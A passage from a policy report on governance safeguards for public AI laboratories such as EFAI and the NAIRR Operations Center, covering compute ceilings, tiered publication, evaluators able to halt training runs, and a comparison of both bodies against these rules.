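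The simplest ceiling is a limit on the FLOP used to train a model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If EFAI adopted that threshold, its planned hours would still be enough to train about a dozen models of the maximum size each year. However, the limit would be 2% of the estimated compute for Grok 4, and if frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, it would be less than 0.1% of the frontier two years later. A laboratory bound by it would soon be able to study how new models behave only by downloading them.

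A ceiling could instead rise with the field, allowing the laboratory to train any model no more capable than the best open-weight model that people can already download. Such a model would add little new danger, and the laboratory would stay only a few months behind the leading companies. But the ceiling would stop rising if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, which is when a public model would be most useful as insurance.

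Either ceiling leaves governments dependent on private companies for the most capable systems. British testers experienced this dependence when Anthropic withheld a new model from everyone outside the United States. Supporters of sovereignty are therefore unlikely to accept a ceiling. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to be able to advance the world's most capable systems one day, and it proposes earning income from technology licences and compute rental. Both aims would give managers reasons to resist a limit.

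Under tiered publication, a laboratory publishes most results, shares some only with approved researchers, and withholds a few. The US National Institutes of Health has long done this with genetic data. Anyone can see the summaries, but researchers must apply for individual records and agree to conditions. The system has protected patients while letting thousands of scientists work with the data. In April 2025, the agency also used it for national security, barring institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from the restricted tier.

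An AI laboratory would face the same temptation, so it should define the tiers by danger and let an independent panel hear appeals from people it refuses. It would also need staff to check applicants, and researchers without a university behind them would probably lose out. Full publication, as at CERN, is cheaper and fairer, but it only suits results that are safe to publish.

An outside evaluator with the power to stop a run is the strongest safeguard and the one with the least precedent in AI. METR and the other evaluators inside private companies can report what they find, but they can't halt training. In American medical research, a federal regulator can halt work. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the federal office that protects research subjects suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people.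 The university protested, but the suspension held until the university agreed to corrective steps a few days later.

For a public AI laboratory, this could work as follows:

1. Before a large run, the laboratory and the evaluator agree on tests and on the results that would stop it.
2. The laboratory gives the evaluator copies of the model at set points during training.
3. The supercomputing centre lets the run continue past each point only if the evaluator approves.

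Public ownership makes the third step easier than at a company, because the people who control the machines don't work for the laboratory. British officials can already pause AIRR users for urgent national needs. Stopping a run on 10,000 chips for a week would interrupt up to 1.7 million GPU-hours of computing, worth about $2.5 million at $1.50 each, though the centre could give most of that time to other users. Bad tests would do more harm, because an evaluator who stops harmless runs would soon lose the scientists' support, and one who never stops anything would give false reassurance.

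A laboratory doesn't need every rule. The rules on publication and stopping runs are essential if it has no capability ceiling, but with a low ceiling it would rarely have anything too dangerous to publish or any run worth stopping.

### EFAI and the NAIRR centre against the list

Neither of the newest bodies has many of these rules. EFAI's founders have published an announcement but no statutes. NSF has published detailed terms for the NAIRR Operations Center, but they mostly concern the service it provides.

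| Rule | EFAI | NAIRR Operations Center |
|---|---|---|
| Mission clause | Non-profit status and open science announced, statutes to come | Four goals in NSF's call, including trustworthy AI, but no law of its own |
| Reserved share for safety | None announced | None, though the House bill as introduced had one |
| Independent allocation | Committee to help write the rules | NSF keeps the main decisions |
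| Multi-year funding | Private pledges for five years, public hours under study | Five years for the centre, yearly budgets and donations for the pilot's computing |
| Capability ceiling | None announced | None |
| Tiered publication | Licences undecided | No rule for models |
| Evaluator who can stop a run | None announced | None, only a review of the centre's performance |

EFAI's mission has been easy to change so far. The laboratory appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the initiative was due to launch in late March 2026, and MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists AI agents among its early priorities. EFAI launched in December, about eight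 months late, and Libnanews doesn't include agents among its research directions. Dropping agents may make the laboratory less of a competitor to the leading companies, but its managers will set the first programmes and can put agents back.

The founders still have time to write firmer rules. Before operations begin, they have to choose the management, set up the consortium and the company, and reserve the computing time. EU law requires the consortium's statutes to describe its tasks, and the Commission has to approve the statutes. Adding one sentence to them on research into how AI systems fail would give safety researchers something to cite when they ask for computing time. The Commission could ask for that sentence, but it has described the earlier initiative's purpose as competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI.

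The allocation rules matter most in the short run. The laboratory itself will allocate the compute, and its advisory committee includes researchers and entrepreneurs who might want some of it. The founders have not announced a rule on conflicts of interest. A separate panel to allocate the reserved hours would be easy to add now, but much harder once every hour has a user.

The NAIRR centre needs fewer rules because NSF has barred it from doing its own research or running the computers, so it can't enter the AI race and has no models to withhold. Its users could still train models on the machines it connects them to, but rules for that would have to come from NSF or from the agencies and companies that supply the compute. The most useful addition would be the House bill's reserved share of computing time, particularly if Congress set a percentage for safety, separate from privacy and ethics.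 If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, NSF could reserve the time itself, but a later director could cancel the reservation just as easily.
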